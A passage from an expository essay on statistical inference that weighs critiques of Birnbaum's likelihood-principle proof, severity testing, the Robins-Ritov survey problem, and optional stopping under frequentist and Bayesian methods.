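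Gandenberger makes a similar distinction between Birnbaum's principles and what he calls their operational counterparts. The counterparts are instructions to condition, or to reduce the data to a sufficient statistic, and a frequentist cannot follow both in the mixture. Birnbaum's own principles are only claims that certain outcomes are equivalent, and such claims cannot contradict one another. A Bayesian with a fixed prior satisfies all of the principles without choosing a sample space, so they must be consistent.

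The critics are right on the logical question. Birnbaum's premises are equations between values of Ev, and three such equations imply the fourth. Mayo's premises are consistent with violating the likelihood principle, but they are not Birnbaum's. This doesn't settle which premises a frequentist has reason to accept, and Mayo's argument has more force on that question. Cox's example of the scales is a convincing argument for an instruction to use the scale that did the weighing. Birnbaum wrote in 1975 that stating conditionality as an unqualified equivalence had led him to "the monster of the likelihood axiom". Mayo cites the remark as support for her view that conditionality works in one direction only, while Gandenberger cites it as evidence that Birnbaum meant an equivalence and knew that the proof needed one.

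However, Mayo agrees that the final inference from the third-tail plan should be the same whether or not a coin flip selected that plan. So her frequentist satisfies Birnbaum's conditionality equation, at least for final inferences. She rejects his sufficiency equation instead. Hennig openly argues that frequentists should not accept sufficiency in the generality that Birnbaum needs, because in the mixture it discards the record of which experiment produced the data. Gandenberger answers that conditionality already makes this information irrelevant. That does not seem right, because conditionality makes only the unused plan irrelevant and leaves open whether the plan that was carried out matters.

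A drawback of rejecting sufficiency here is that Hennig's frequentist lets the p-value depend on the name of the plan, which the assistant could fill in with the ten-sided die without losing any information about θ. The natural defence, that the plan determines which error probabilities apply, presupposes that error probabilities are part of the evidence, which the proof was supposed to disprove.

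### Conditioning in chains

Evans objects to a different step. He treats each principle as a relation, a set of pairs in which each member of a pair is an experiment together with its outcome. If being related is to mean having the same evidence, the relation must be transitive, so whenever A is related to B and B to C, A must also be related to C.

Many sensible relations are not transitive. The numbers 2 and 6 have a common factor greater than 1, and so do 6 and 3, but 2 and 3 do not. We could make the relation transitive by adding every pair that a chain connects. But any two whole numbers above 1 are connected through their product, so the enlarged relation would hold between all of them, whether or not they have a common factor greater than 1.

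Evans's conditionality relation pairs an outcome of an experiment with the same outcome of the smaller experiment that results from conditioning on an ancillary statistic. It covers every ancillary, not only the choice between the parts of a mixture. Lincovil Curivil and Patriota (2026), in *Birnbaum's principles in Venn diagrams*, show with a small example that this relation is not transitive. An experiment produces two digits, each 0 or 1, and θ is either 1 or 2:

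| Outcome | (0,0) | (0,1) | (1,0) | (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability if θ = 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Probability if θ = 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Each of the two digits is 0 with probability ½ under both values of θ, so each is ancillary on its own. Together they are informative, because they are more likely to match if θ is 2.

Suppose the outcome is (0,0). Conditioning on the first digit leaves an experiment with outcomes (0,0) and (0,1). Conditioning on the second leaves one with outcomes (0,0) and (1,0). In both, (0,0) has probability 0.2 if θ is 1 and 0.6 if θ is 2. Each smaller experiment is one conditioning step away from the original, so a chain through the original connects them. But no single conditioning step leads from one to the other, because the only ancillary statistic in a two-outcome experiment of this kind is a constant.

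A frequentist would hardly object to equating these two experiments, because they are the same apart from the labels of their outcomes. In Evans's own example, they really do differ:

| Outcome | (1,1) | (1,2) | (2,1) | (2,2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability if θ = 1 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/6 | 2/6 |
| Probability if θ = 2 | 1/12 | 3/12 | 5/12 | 3/12 |

Again, both digits are ancillary. After (1,1), the maximum likelihood estimate is θ = 1, and the data are twice as probable under θ = 1 as under θ = 2, whichever digit we condition on. But the accuracy of the estimate depends on which digit we choose. If θ is 1, the estimate is right half the time given the first digit and a third of the time given the second. If θ is 2, it is right three-quarters of the time given the first digit and five-sixths of the time given the second. Evans doubts that a frequentist would regard the two conditional experiments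 as equally informative, yet a chain of conditioning steps connects them.

Evans then proves that adding all such chains to the conditionality relation, even without sufficiency, produces exactly the likelihood relation, which pairs any two outcomes with proportional likelihood functions. On his reading, Birnbaum proved only that someone who accepts sufficiency, conditionality and all the equivalences generated by chains of the two must accept the likelihood principle. He sees no compelling reason to accept all these equivalences, and thinks the theorem is almost vacuous once it includes their acceptance as a hypothesis. *Measuring Statistical Evidence* (2024) adopts the same reading and concludes that the theorem does not support the likelihood principle.

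In his comment on Mayo, Evans argues for Bayesian inference with proper priors, not for frequentism. A form of the likelihood principle follows directly from that approach, but he says he does not want faulty reasoning used to support a sound theory. He suggests that frequentists condition only on an ancillary that is a function of every maximal ancillary, meaning every ancillary that cannot be made more detailed. In his example the only such statistic is a constant, so a frequentist would not condition at all. He admits it is unclear how many frequentists would like this.

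### What a computer check settles

Lincovil Curivil and Patriota verified the finite version of these results in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. GPT-6 Astra, an AI model from OpenAI, helped with the formal proofs, and the two statisticians checked that the formal statements match those in their paper. The verification covers counterparts of all ten numbered results in Evans's paper.

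Their central construction connects any two outcomes with proportional likelihood functions by four conditioning steps, two of them taken in reverse. The third-tail plan has no upper limit on the number of tosses and θ has infinitely many possible values, so the coin example is not finite as it stands. But we can cap the tosses at a million and restrict θ to a fine grid without affecting the likelihood functions on that grid. Write L for θ⁹(1 − θ)³ again. The chain is then:

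1. Embed the twelve-toss plan in a larger experiment, in which it has a total probability of 0.1 and two additional outcomes share the rest. Nine heads now has probability 0.1 × 220L = 22L. Conditioning on the original outcomes would recover the plan, so this is a conditioning step in reverse.
2. Give one of the additional outcomes probability ½ − 22L. Together with nine heads, it has probability ½ for every θ, so whether one of these two outcomes occurs is ancillary. Conditioning on it leaves a two-outcome experiment in which nine heads has probability 44L.
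3. Embed this two-outcome experiment in a larger one that also contains the third-tail plan, with a total probability of 0.4. The observed outcome of that plan has probability 0.4 × 55L = 22L, so the same two-outcome experiment fits.
4. Condition on the outcomes of the third-tail plan.

Lincovil Curivil and Patriota also state the result in terms of statistical procedures. If a procedure always gives the same report for outcomes one conditioning step apart, it gives the same report for all outcomes with proportional likelihood functions. A procedure that respects conditionality in this sense therefore respects the likelihood principle. Respecting sufficiency is a weaker requirement. Suppose the observed outcome of one two-outcome experiment has probability 0.1 if θ = θ₁ and 0.2 if θ = θ₂, and the observed outcome of another has probabilities 0.2 and 0.4. The likelihood functions are proportional,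 but the likelihood-ratio test of θ₁ gives p-values of 0.1 and 0.2. The p-value from this test always respects sufficiency, so it must violate conditionality.

The computer check rules out a hidden mistake in the derivation for finite experiments, given the definitions. It also required the two statisticians to state some choices that Evans had left implicit. One was whether renaming outcomes counts as a conditioning step. In their definition it does not. Their two-digit example, unlike Evans's example, depends on this, because renaming (0,1) as (1,0) would turn one conditional experiment into the other.

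Lincovil Curivil and Patriota are clear that the check cannot show that these definitions capture what a statistician should mean by evidence. Once a single function Ev assigns a value to every experiment and outcome, equality of those values is automatically transitive. Lean cannot determine whether such an equality is the right way to represent conditionality, because that is a question about inference.

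Peña and Berger reply that the extra hypothesis Evans demands was there all along, because Birnbaum wrote his principles as equations between values of Ev. Even without Ev, they argue, the additional pairs are only those that someone can reach by repeatedly applying principles they accept, and it would be strange to accept each step but not the result. They also note that Evans's relation is stronger than Birnbaum's proof requires. If conditionality covers only fifty-fifty mixtures, it does not connect the two conditional experiments in Evans's example, and sufficiency is no longer redundant.

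Peña and Berger have the better case about the proof. A frequentist who accepts both equations in Evans's example, but denies that the two conditional experiments carry equal evidence, contradicts herself. If she wants to keep the different accuracy figures, she should reject one of the equations. Evans's argument therefore works better as an objection to a premise, the broad form of conditionality, than as the discovery of a missing hypothesis. The objection is strong because a frequentist who conditions on every available ancillary has no single accuracy to report. It is much weaker against conditionality for real mixtures, where one known random procedure selects the experiment.

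Sture Holm in 1985 and Ole Barndorff-Nielsen in 1995 offered a different way to avoid the conclusion, which Lincovil Curivil and Patriota describe but do not develop. On this reading, conditioning refines the evidence instead of preserving it. The relation between a mixture and the experiment actually run is then an ordering, like "is at least as detailed as", not an equality. Two detailed maps can both improve on the same rough map without agreeing with each other. Likewise, the twelve-toss result and the third-tail result can each refine what the mixture shows without implying anything about how they compare. The four-step chain also fails, because it keeps switching between refining and its reverse.

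This fits the one-way instruction that Mayo finds in Cox's example, but it is unclear what the refinement adds. The outcome of the mixture already includes the name of the plan, so someone who conditions on the plan learns nothing new. If Ev stands for everything the data show, there seems to be nothing to refine. The ordering makes more sense if Ev stands for a report calculated over a chosen sample space, since 0.073 is arguably more relevant than 0.053 for someone who tossed the coin twelve times. A frequentist who defends the refinement this way therefore needs an independent reason to think evidence consists of such reports.

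## Why frequentists count outcomes that were not observed

A frequentist who rejects one of Birnbaum's premises needs a reason to think that error probabilities matter after the data have been observed. Neyman and Pearson appeal to the reliability of procedures, and Mayo appeals to the quality of the evidence in a single case. A third argument comes from a survey problem in which methods that obey the likelihood principle can give badly wrong answers.

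### Guarantees for a procedure

If a statistical test is a rule of behaviour, as Neyman thought, its error rates depend on what it prescribes for every possible outcome. Similarly, someone choosing between two medical screening tests wants to know how each performs on all patients, not only on the last patient tested.

The coverage guarantee doesn't require anyone to repeat the same experiment thousands of times, though a common objection assumes it does. If a statistician works on a different problem every day and always uses a method with 95% coverage, about 95% of the resulting intervals will contain the truth. Robins and Ritov (1997), in *Toward a curse of dimensionality appropriate (CODA) asymptotic theory for semi-parametric models*, state their guarantee this way, as coverage over all the trials a statistician analyses in a lifetime.

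The online essay *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* makes a similar argument. It agrees that imaginary repetitions of one experiment are a strange thing to care about, but argues that the intervals people actually label "95%" should be right about 95% of the time. If a programmer simulated data with a known physical constant and the "95%" intervals contained that constant only 1% of the time, the programmer would suspect a bug. A Bayesian's 95% intervals are right 95% of the time on average over constants drawn from the prior, but they may be right less often for the particular constant that engineers need.

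This is a good reason to care about error rates when choosing a procedure. It does not contradict the likelihood principle, which concerns what the data show after someone has collected them.

### Severe tests

Mayo's argument does contradict it. She counts data as evidence for a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test. As Meichtry explains in *Mayo’s Post-data Severity Evaluation*, the severity with which a claim passes a test is the probability that, if the claim were false, the test would have produced a result that fits the claim less well than the actual result does.

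*First Look at N-P Methods as Severe Tests* (2018) applies this to a water plant after an accident. Inspectors take 100 measurements to test whether the mean temperature μ of the discharged water is above 150 degrees Fahrenheit. The measurements have a standard deviation of 10 degrees, so the sample mean has a standard error of 10/√100 = 1 degree. A test at roughly the 2.5% level rejects μ ≤ 150 if the sample mean is at least 152. In *Need to Reformulate Tests* (2019), the observed mean is exactly 152.

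To find the severity of the claim that μ is above some value μ₁, we calculate the probability of a sample mean of 152 or less if μ equals μ₁. (If μ is lower still, that probability is higher, so μ₁ is the worst case.)

| Claim | Severity |
|---|---|
| μ > 150 | 0.977 |
| μ > 151 | 0.841 |
| μ > 152 | 0.500 |
| μ > 153 | 0.159 |

The data are good evidence that the water is above 150 degrees and poor evidence that it is above 153. If μ were exactly 153, 84% of samples would have had a higher mean than this one. Reporting only that the test rejected μ ≤ 150 would not distinguish between these claims. The 84% calculation uses the actual result instead of the cut-off, but it still adds up the probabilities of sample means that did not occur.

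*Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* criticises severity because it does not converge on the truth as the sample grows unless the threshold for "severe" rises too. If μ is exactly 150, the severity of the false claim μ > 150 is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, however many measurements the inspectors take. So with a fixed threshold of 0.95, they would always have a 5% chance of accepting the claim.

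A Bayesian with a flat prior could accept every number in the table. For example, the posterior probability that μ is above 151 is also 0.841. Many of the intuitions behind severity also fit the likelihood principle. A likelihoodist agrees that readings from a thermometer stuck at 152 are no evidence about the water's temperature, because those readings are equally probable whatever the temperature is. To support error probabilities specifically, Mayo needs cases in which the way the investigators worked changes the severity but not the likelihood function, such as optional stopping and selection.

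### Searching for a significant result

Suppose a company tests twenty drugs on separate groups of patients, each at the 5% level, and none of the drugs works. Each test avoids a false alarm with probability 0.95, so the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64.

Now suppose the company announces only its best result, with a p-value of 0.03. Even if all 20 drugs were useless, the smallest p-value would be 0.03 or lower about 46% of the time. The claim that the drug works has therefore not passed a severe test. A simple correction is to test each drug at the 0.25% level (0.05/20), which keeps the chance of any false alarm just below 5%.

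The likelihood function for the announced drug's effect, calculated from its own trial, is the same whether the company tested one drug or twenty. *Statistical “reforms” without philosophy are blind* (2015) treats p-values' sensitivity to such searching as a strength. The paper also notes the irony that critics in the debate about failed replications blame the original studies for hunting through data, then recommend methods whose results hunting does not change.

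Bayesians can answer through the prior. Suppose each test has an 80% chance of detecting a drug that works, so a significant result is 0.80/0.05 = 16 times as probable if the drug works as if it doesn't. Someone who gave a single drug even odds of working should be 94% sure that it works after a significant result in its only trial. With twenty drugs, a more reasonable prior might give even odds that exactly one works, or 2.5% for each drug. If the company publishes all twenty results and one is significant, the probability that this drug works is 40%. The results are still 16 times as probable if this drug works as if none does, but the conclusion is weaker because the hypothesis started with a low probability, as with the ace of diamonds and the trick deck.

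If the company publishes only a significant result, the Bayesian must also model the selection. The data are then the company's announcement, and the likelihood is the probability of that announcement. The probability that the company has a significant result to announce is 0.92 if one drug works and 0.64 if none does, so an announcement alone favours "one drug works" by a factor of only 1.4. If the company picks at random among its significant results, the probability that the announced drug works is 33%.

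*Updating Probabilities* discusses a condition, called coarsening at random, under which this extra modelling is unnecessary. The condition holds when a given report is equally likely under every underlying outcome compatible with it. Selective publication usually violates this condition.

These replies are consistent with the likelihood principle, but they make the correction depend on the prior. A scientist who was already convinced that the seventh drug was promising need not discount its result because colleagues tested nineteen others. A frequentist will see this as a loophole, but it is hard to explain why a trial of the eighth drug should weaken the evidence about the seventh. The frequentist also has to decide whether the search includes all the tests in the paper, in the laboratory, or in the scientist's career. Selection is a strong reason for researchers to disclose how they chose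 their results, but a weaker reason to treat error probabilities as evidence.

### A survey with known sampling probabilities

Robins and Ritov's example is harder for Bayesians because it depends on neither concealment nor a search. Robins and Wasserman used a simplified version in their 2000 review of conditioning, likelihood and coherence, and again in *Robins and Wasserman Respond to a Nobel Prize Winner* (2012).

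A researcher wants to know ψ, the proportion of a population who would answer yes to some question. She draws n people at random and records characteristics X for each, perhaps 100,000 numbers for each of 1,000 people. Obtaining answers is expensive, so for each person she flips a biased coin that lands heads with probability π(X), and asks the question only if it lands heads. She chose the function π, so she knows it exactly, and she kept it at or above some positive number δ. She doesn't know θ(x), the probability that someone with characteristics x would say yes. ψ is the average of θ(x) over the population.

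The standard frequentist solution is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which weights each yes by the inverse of the probability of asking that person:

ψ̂ = (1/n) Σ RᵢYᵢ / π(Xᵢ)

Here Rᵢ is 1 if she asked person i and 0 otherwise, and Yᵢ is 1 for a yes. Someone who had a one-in-four chance of being asked counts as four people. For a person with characteristics x, the expected contribution is π(x)θ(x)/π(x) = θ(x), so the estimator is unbiased whatever the function θ is. Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on averages, also provides an interval with coverage of at least 1 − α at every sample size:

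ψ̂ ± √(ln(2/α) / 2nδ²)

The guarantee is fairly loose. With 1,000 people and δ = 1/4, the 95% interval extends 0.17 in each direction. But the guarantee requires no assumption about θ, and the interval shrinks as the sample grows.

The likelihood function is the product of two parts:

∏ π(Xᵢ)^Rᵢ (1 − π(Xᵢ))^(1−Rᵢ) × ∏ θ(Xᵢ)^(RᵢYᵢ) (1 − θ(Xᵢ))^(Rᵢ(1−Yᵢ))

The first part is a known constant, like the 220 and 55 in the coin example. Suppose two surveys drew the same people, asked the same subset of them and got the same answers, but used different sampling probabilities. Their likelihood functions are proportional, so under the likelihood principle they carry the same evidence about θ, and therefore about ψ. The Horvitz–Thompson estimates differ because they depend on the probability that the researcher would have left out each person she asked.

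A short proof by Ritov, Bickel and colleagues (2014), in *The Bayesian Analysis of Complex, High-Dimensional Models*, shows what can go wrong without the sampling probabilities. Divide the population into so many small cells that a sample almost never includes two people from the same cell. The sampling probability is 1/4 in half the cells and 3/4 in the other half, in no discernible pattern. In world A, everyone has a 5/8 chance of saying yes. In world B, each person's chance of saying yes equals their sampling probability, so the average is 1/2. These are the expected numbers for a sample of 1,600:

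| | People asked | Yes in world A | Yes in world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 people with probability 1/4 | 200 | 125 | 50 |
| 800 people with probability 3/4 | 600 | 375 | 450 |
| Total | 800 | 500 | 500 |

Someone who ignores the sampling probabilities expects 500 yeses from 800 people in both worlds, and so cannot tell whether ψ is 5/8 or 1/2. The weighted estimator can distinguish them, since it gives (125 × 4 + 375 × 4/3)/1600 = 5/8 in world A and (50 × 4 + 450 × 4/3)/1600 = 1/2 in world B. Robins and Ritov proved more generally that no estimator that ignores π can be uniformly consistent. An estimator is uniformly consistent if, beyond some sample size, its estimate is probably close to the truth for every possible θ.

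A Bayesian who looked at this table would notice that the two groups answer differently, but to use that fact, the Bayesian needs a prior that connects θ with π. Ritov and colleagues argue that there is often no reason to have one. They imagine a university survey of students' academic interests, with a design that draws on everything the university knows about its students. A statistician wants to use the survey to estimate how many students are firstborn children. She forms her prior from the students' characteristics, then learns the sampling probabilities. She seems to have no reason to change her beliefs about birth order in response, and if she doesn't, her posterior is the same as if she had never seen the probabilities.

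A connection between θ and π like the one in world B can arise in practice. In a telephone survey, older people may be both more likely to answer and more likely to favour a certain product. Two unrelated patterns can also be strongly correlated by chance. Ritov and colleagues demonstrate this in a related problem with two images from a software package, one of a simulated jet of fluid and one of a spine. They add noise to the first image and estimate a weighted sum of its original pixels, using the second image as the weights. A Bayesian reconstruction of the first image has a mean squared error about 65% lower than the noisy image. But the weighted sum calculated from the reconstruction has a typical error of 19.01, compared with 1.04 from the noisy image, because many small biases in the reconstruction add up instead of cancelling.

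### The Bayesian replies

The economist Christopher Sims proposed discarding the original data and modelling only the weighted answers RY/π(X). The resulting posterior closely follows the Horvitz–Thompson estimate. Robins and Wasserman agree that this works, but find it odd for a Bayesian to throw data away. They call such methods "frequentist pursuit" and ask why anyone who wants frequentist guarantees would not use the frequentist estimator.

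Others keep the data and extend the model. *Bayesian Estimators for Robins-Ritov's Problem* (Harmeling and Toussaint, 2007) does this and derives estimators very similar to Horvitz–Thompson. Ritov and colleagues construct a prior in which each cell's θ depends on its sampling probability, and it reproduces the weighted estimate. However, the same prior gives bad estimates of other quantities, such as the proportion of yeses among people with high sampling probabilities, so the Bayesian has to know in advance which quantity the posterior will be used to estimate.

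The blog post *On that example of Robins and Ritov* (2022) keeps the prior and changes how the statistician uses the posterior. The author simulates new answers from the posterior, averages over new flips of the sampling coins, and gets almost exactly the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. Because of this averaging, the calculation again includes outcomes that did not occur. The author concedes that linking a Bayesian model to a population requires information from outside the model, and that the non-Bayesian solution is far easier to find.

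In *Inverse Probability Weighting*, Datta and Polson (2026) defend a simple Bayesian estimator that ignores π and is roughly the proportion of yeses among the people asked. In simulations with θ unrelated to π, samples of 100 and sampling probabilities as low as 0.01, its mean squared error was about 0.005, compared with 0.023 for Horvitz–Thompson. When they made θ partly depend on π, the Bayesian estimator became biased, as they expected. In world B it would settle on 5/8, however large the sample.

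The most convincing Bayesian diagnosis is that the prior is at fault. *In Nonparametric and High-Dimensional Models, Bayesian Ignorability is an Informative Prior* (Linero, 2021) examines what independent priors imply about selection bias, the difference between the people asked and the whole population. In world B this bias is 5/8 − 1/2 = 1/8. Suppose there are a million cells, and θ is independent across cells under the prior, with a standard deviation of 1/4 in each. Chance correlations between θ and π then almost completely cancel out. The prior standard deviation of the selection bias is only 0.000125, so a bias of 1/8 is a thousand standard deviations away. The prior therefore implies near-certainty that there is no selection bias, even though it seems to express ignorance about every cell.

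Few people who worry about selection bias would accept that prior once they saw this consequence. Linero's remedy is to let the outcome model depend on the selection probability π, which applied Bayesians already recommended on practical grounds. The likelihood principle assumes that the choice of experiment carries no information about θ, so the remedy is compatible with the principle if the researcher's choice of π may carry such information. Robins and Wasserman reply that a Bayesian could first ask the designer for all her opinions about θ, after which π should add no information. A Bayesian who still makes the prior depend on π, only to get good coverage, lets the design affect the conclusion in a way the principle forbids.

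The example shows that following the likelihood principle with a convenient prior can be dangerous when there are far more unknowns than data. The weighted estimator protects against the error even if nobody notices what the prior implies. The example does not refute the principle, since a Bayesian can consistently regard world B as almost impossible.

### When the guarantee does not fit the data

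A guarantee that averages over the sample space can be worthless for the sample in hand. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate of a proportion can exceed 1, which is impossible. Datta and Polson retell a more extreme case by the statistician Debabrata Basu, in which a circus owner wants to estimate the total weight of his fifty elephants by weighing one. He would choose Sambo, an elephant of typical size, and multiply by fifty. The circus statistician insists on random sampling, with a probability of 99/100 for Sambo and 1/4900 for each of the others. If the draw picks Sambo, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate for the whole herd is Sambo's weight times 100/99. If it picks Jumbo, the largest, the estimate is Jumbo's weight times 4,900. The estimator is unbiased, but every estimate it can produce is absurd. (Dividing by the sum of the weights, as the statistician Jaroslav Hájek suggested, gives fifty times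 the weight of whichever elephant the draw picks.)

Confidence intervals can have the same problem. Suppose someone weighs a speck of dust on a scale whose errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1 gram. The interval that extends 1.96 grams on either side of the reading contains the true weight 95% of the time, whatever the weight is. If the reading is −2.5 grams, the interval runs from −4.46 to −0.54 grams. Weights can't be negative, so the interval is certainly wrong. The guarantee still holds, because the procedure allows 5% of intervals to miss the true weight, but nobody should report 95% confidence in this one. A Bayesian with a flat prior over non-negative weights would report a range of 0 to about 0.92 grams.

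### Conditional frequentist methods

Many frequentists respond by calculating error rates over only those outcomes that resemble the data in some relevant way. In Berger and Wolpert's example of the two readings, a conditional frequentist reports 100% when the readings differ and 50% when they agree, rather than the overall 75%. These are still long-run frequencies and need no prior. The overall guarantee also holds, because a method with 95% coverage in every subset has 95% coverage overall. Conditioning sometimes reduces power, as with Cox's two scales.

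How to choose the subset is less clear. In a textbook Mayo quotes, Erich Lehmann and Joseph Romano write that the answer "cannot be found within the model but depends on the context". That is reasonable advice for a factory and a laboratory with different aims, but it makes the strength of the evidence depend on the purpose of the analysis.

Conditioning on an ancillary statistic doesn't help with the speck of dust, because every non-constant feature of the single reading has a distribution that depends on the weight. A frequentist can instead construct 95% intervals that always contain some possible weight, but this means redesigning the procedure, not conditioning. Conditioning on everything observed doesn't help either. Among outcomes identical to the observed one, the procedure always gives the same answer, so its error rate is either 0 or 1, and the statistician doesn't know which.

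Some guarantees hold without any choice of subset. Walley (2002), in *Reconciling frequentist properties with the likelihood principle*, formulates frequentist principles, including some for conditional inference, that ensure a low chance of misleading conclusions whatever the true parameter value, and shows that they are compatible with the likelihood principle. A simple case shows how this is possible. Choose a rival value θ₁ in advance and let θ₀ be the truth. Let A be the set of outcomes at least 20 times as probable under θ₁ as under θ₀. Then

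Pr(A; θ₀) ≤ Pr(A; θ₁)/20 ≤ 1/20.

So the data will favour the false rival by a factor of 20 or more at most 5% of the time, in any experiment. The statistician can report the likelihood ratio without consulting the sample space and still have a guaranteed limit on the error rate. But requiring a ratio of 20 is a stricter standard of evidence than an ordinary one-sided 5% test. For a normal mean, it requires a result about 2.45 standard errors from θ₀, even with the most favourable choice of θ₁, while the ordinary test requires only 1.64.

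## Stopping rules and the risk of a foregone conclusion

Under the likelihood principle, a coin tosser's decision about when to stop does not affect the evidence the tosses provide. This seems harmless when the choice is between stopping after twelve tosses and stopping after the third tail, but less so when the tosser checks the results after every toss and stops as soon as they support a desired conclusion. Critics of the principle argue that this tactic can make a false conclusion inevitable, and that no account of evidence should ignore it.

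### Why the stopping rule drops out

Fletcher (2023), in *The Stopping Rule Principle and Confirmational Reliability*, splits the probability of a complete record z into two factors:

f(z; θ) = g(z; θ) × s(z)

The factor g is the probability of the observations. The factor s is the probability that the experimenter continues after every observation except the last and then stops. Under the plan to wait for the third tail, s is 1 for any series that ends with its third tail and 0 for any other. A particular series of nine heads and three tails that fits both the tosser's plans therefore has probability θ⁹(1 − θ)³ under each. The factors 220 and 55 appear only when we add up the probabilities of the different orders.

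If s does not depend on θ, it is a constant factor in the likelihood function. Two experiments that produce the same observations under different stopping rules then have proportional likelihood functions, so by the likelihood principle they provide the same evidence. This is called the stopping rule principle. In 1963 Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and L. J. Savage concluded from it that researchers may stop collecting data when they are tired, when the telephone rings or when the money runs out.

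The principle applies only if the stopping rule gives no information about θ beyond what the observations give. A drug trial violates this condition if its organisers stop because they hear that another trial of the same drug went badly. The choice of rule can also be informative if it reveals something the experimenter knows about θ.

### Testing until the result is significant

The usual p-value assumes that the researcher fixed the sample size in advance and kept to it. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, reports a survey of 40 cancer trials in which practice was more flexible. Although 34 had specified the number of patients beforehand, the organisers of 33 had analysed results while the trial was still running. Of the 38 organisers who answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had no such rule.

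Pocock also gives the chance of at least one false alarm if researchers compare two equally good treatments at regular intervals, together with the stricter level they should use at each test to keep the overall chance at 5%:

| Number of tests | Chance of a false alarm, testing at 5% each time | Level needed at each test for 5% overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.94% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
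| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |
| 100 | 37% | |
| 1,000 | 53% | |

*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) reports almost the same figure for a simulated school trial. With 100 checks as each group grew from 10 to 1,000 pupils, 37.6% of 20,000 runs produced a significant result even though the treatment had no effect.

The stricter levels restore the guarantee, but the same data can then lead to different verdicts. In a lymphoma trial that Pocock uses as an illustration, tumours shrank in 23 of 67 patients on one drug combination and 31 of 59 on another, which gives a p-value of about 0.04. With five planned analyses, a result at any of them needs a p-value below 0.0158 to be significant, so this difference is not. A researcher who had planned a single analysis of the same 126 patients could have declared it significant, although under the stopping rule principle the evidence is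 the same in both cases.

Without a correction or a limit on the sample size, a significant result is certain to come eventually. Suppose the observations have a standard deviation of 1 and, if the null hypothesis is true, a mean of 0. Let Sₙ be their sum after n observations. A two-sided 5% test rejects the null hypothesis when Sₙ is more than 1.96√n from zero. At any particular n this has a 5% chance of happening, but the sum wanders, and over an endless series its largest excursions grow faster than √n. By the law of the iterated logarithm, they come arbitrarily close to

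√(2n ln ln n)

infinitely often. Since ln ln n grows without limit, the excursions eventually exceed 1.96√n, or any other fixed multiple of √n. An experimenter who tests after every observation is therefore sure to reach significance at the 5% level, and at any stricter level too.

Reaching significance this way can take a very long time. The expression above overtakes 1.96√n at about 920 observations but overtakes 3√n only at about 10³⁹, though a lucky series can cross either line much sooner. In practice, the danger comes from checking the data a moderate number of times. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) examines online experiments in which companies compare two versions of a product and can watch the p-value continuously. Even users who also wait until a sample-size calculator indicates that they have enough data would have more than twice the nominal error rate by 10,000 observations.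 Readers may not notice anything wrong because, as *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) points out, a scientist could wait for a p-value of 0.04 to avoid appearing to have stopped at 0.05.

### What protects a Bayesian

If the null hypothesis is a single value of θ with a positive prior probability, there is a limit on how often a Bayesian who ignores the stopping rule can be misled.

Suppose a Bayesian assigns probability 1/2 to the coin being fair and spreads the other half over alternative values of θ. Let Bₙ be the Bayes factor after n tosses, which is the prior-weighted average probability of the tosses under the alternative values, divided by their probability if the coin is fair. The posterior probability that the coin is fair is 1/(1 + Bₙ), which falls to 0.05 when Bₙ reaches 19.

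To see how often this happens with a fair coin, let p be the probability the alternative gives to heads on the next toss, in light of the tosses so far. Heads multiplies the Bayes factor by p/½ = 2p, and tails multiplies it by 2(1 − p). If the coin is fair, the average multiplier is

½ × 2p + ½ × 2(1 − p) = 1.

So the expected value of the next Bayes factor equals the current one. The Bayes factor, which starts at 1, is therefore a martingale, the mathematical model of a fair game.

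Now suppose an experimenter stops as soon as the Bayes factor reaches 19, or after N tosses if it never does. A gambler cannot make a fair game favourable by choosing when to quit, so the expected Bayes factor at the end is still 1. As it is never negative, we get

1 ≥ 19 × Pr(the Bayes factor reaches 19 within N tosses).

The probability is therefore at most 1/19, or about 5.3%, for every N, so the same bound holds if the tossing never ends. This is a case of Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. Under this inequality, a non-negative martingale that starts at 1 has at most a 1/k chance of ever reaching k.

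The Bayesian is safer than the repeated tester because the Bayesian threshold, measured in standard deviations, rises with the number of tosses. If the alternative treats all values of θ as equally likely, the Bayesian needs 66 heads in 100 tosses to bring the probability that the coin is fair below 0.05, while the tester needs 61 for a significant two-sided result. In 10,000 tosses, the numbers are about 5,192 and 5,098. The excess of heads the Bayesian needs grows roughly in proportion to √(n ln n), which is faster than the fluctuations described by the law of the iterated logarithm.

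Bayes factors also keep their meaning under optional stopping, the practice of using the results so far to decide whether to continue. Any record with a Bayes factor of 10 is ten times as probable under the alternative as under the null hypothesis. The set of all such records is therefore also ten times as probable, whichever stopping rule produced them. Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald (2020), in *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors*, call this property calibration and prove it in general settings.

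In 2014, the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder showed by simulation that the odds between two hypotheses can remain accurate even when they determine when to stop collecting data. He generated 20,000 data sets under each hypothesis and stopped each one when the odds reached 10 to 1 either way or after 25 observations. Among data sets that ended with the same odds, the ratio of those generated under one hypothesis to those generated under the other was close to those odds.

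### Where the protection fails

The bound depends on the prior, and in 1959 Peter Armitage raised a case in which it gives no protection. An experimenter takes measurements with a standard deviation of 1 to estimate their mean μ, starting with a flat prior over the whole number line. After n measurements, the Bayesian 95% interval is the sample mean plus or minus 1.96/√n, the same as the usual confidence interval. If μ is 0, an experimenter who keeps measuring until the interval excludes 0 is certain to succeed. A Bayesian who obeys the stopping rule principle then reports 95% confidence that μ lies in an interval that was certain to exclude it.

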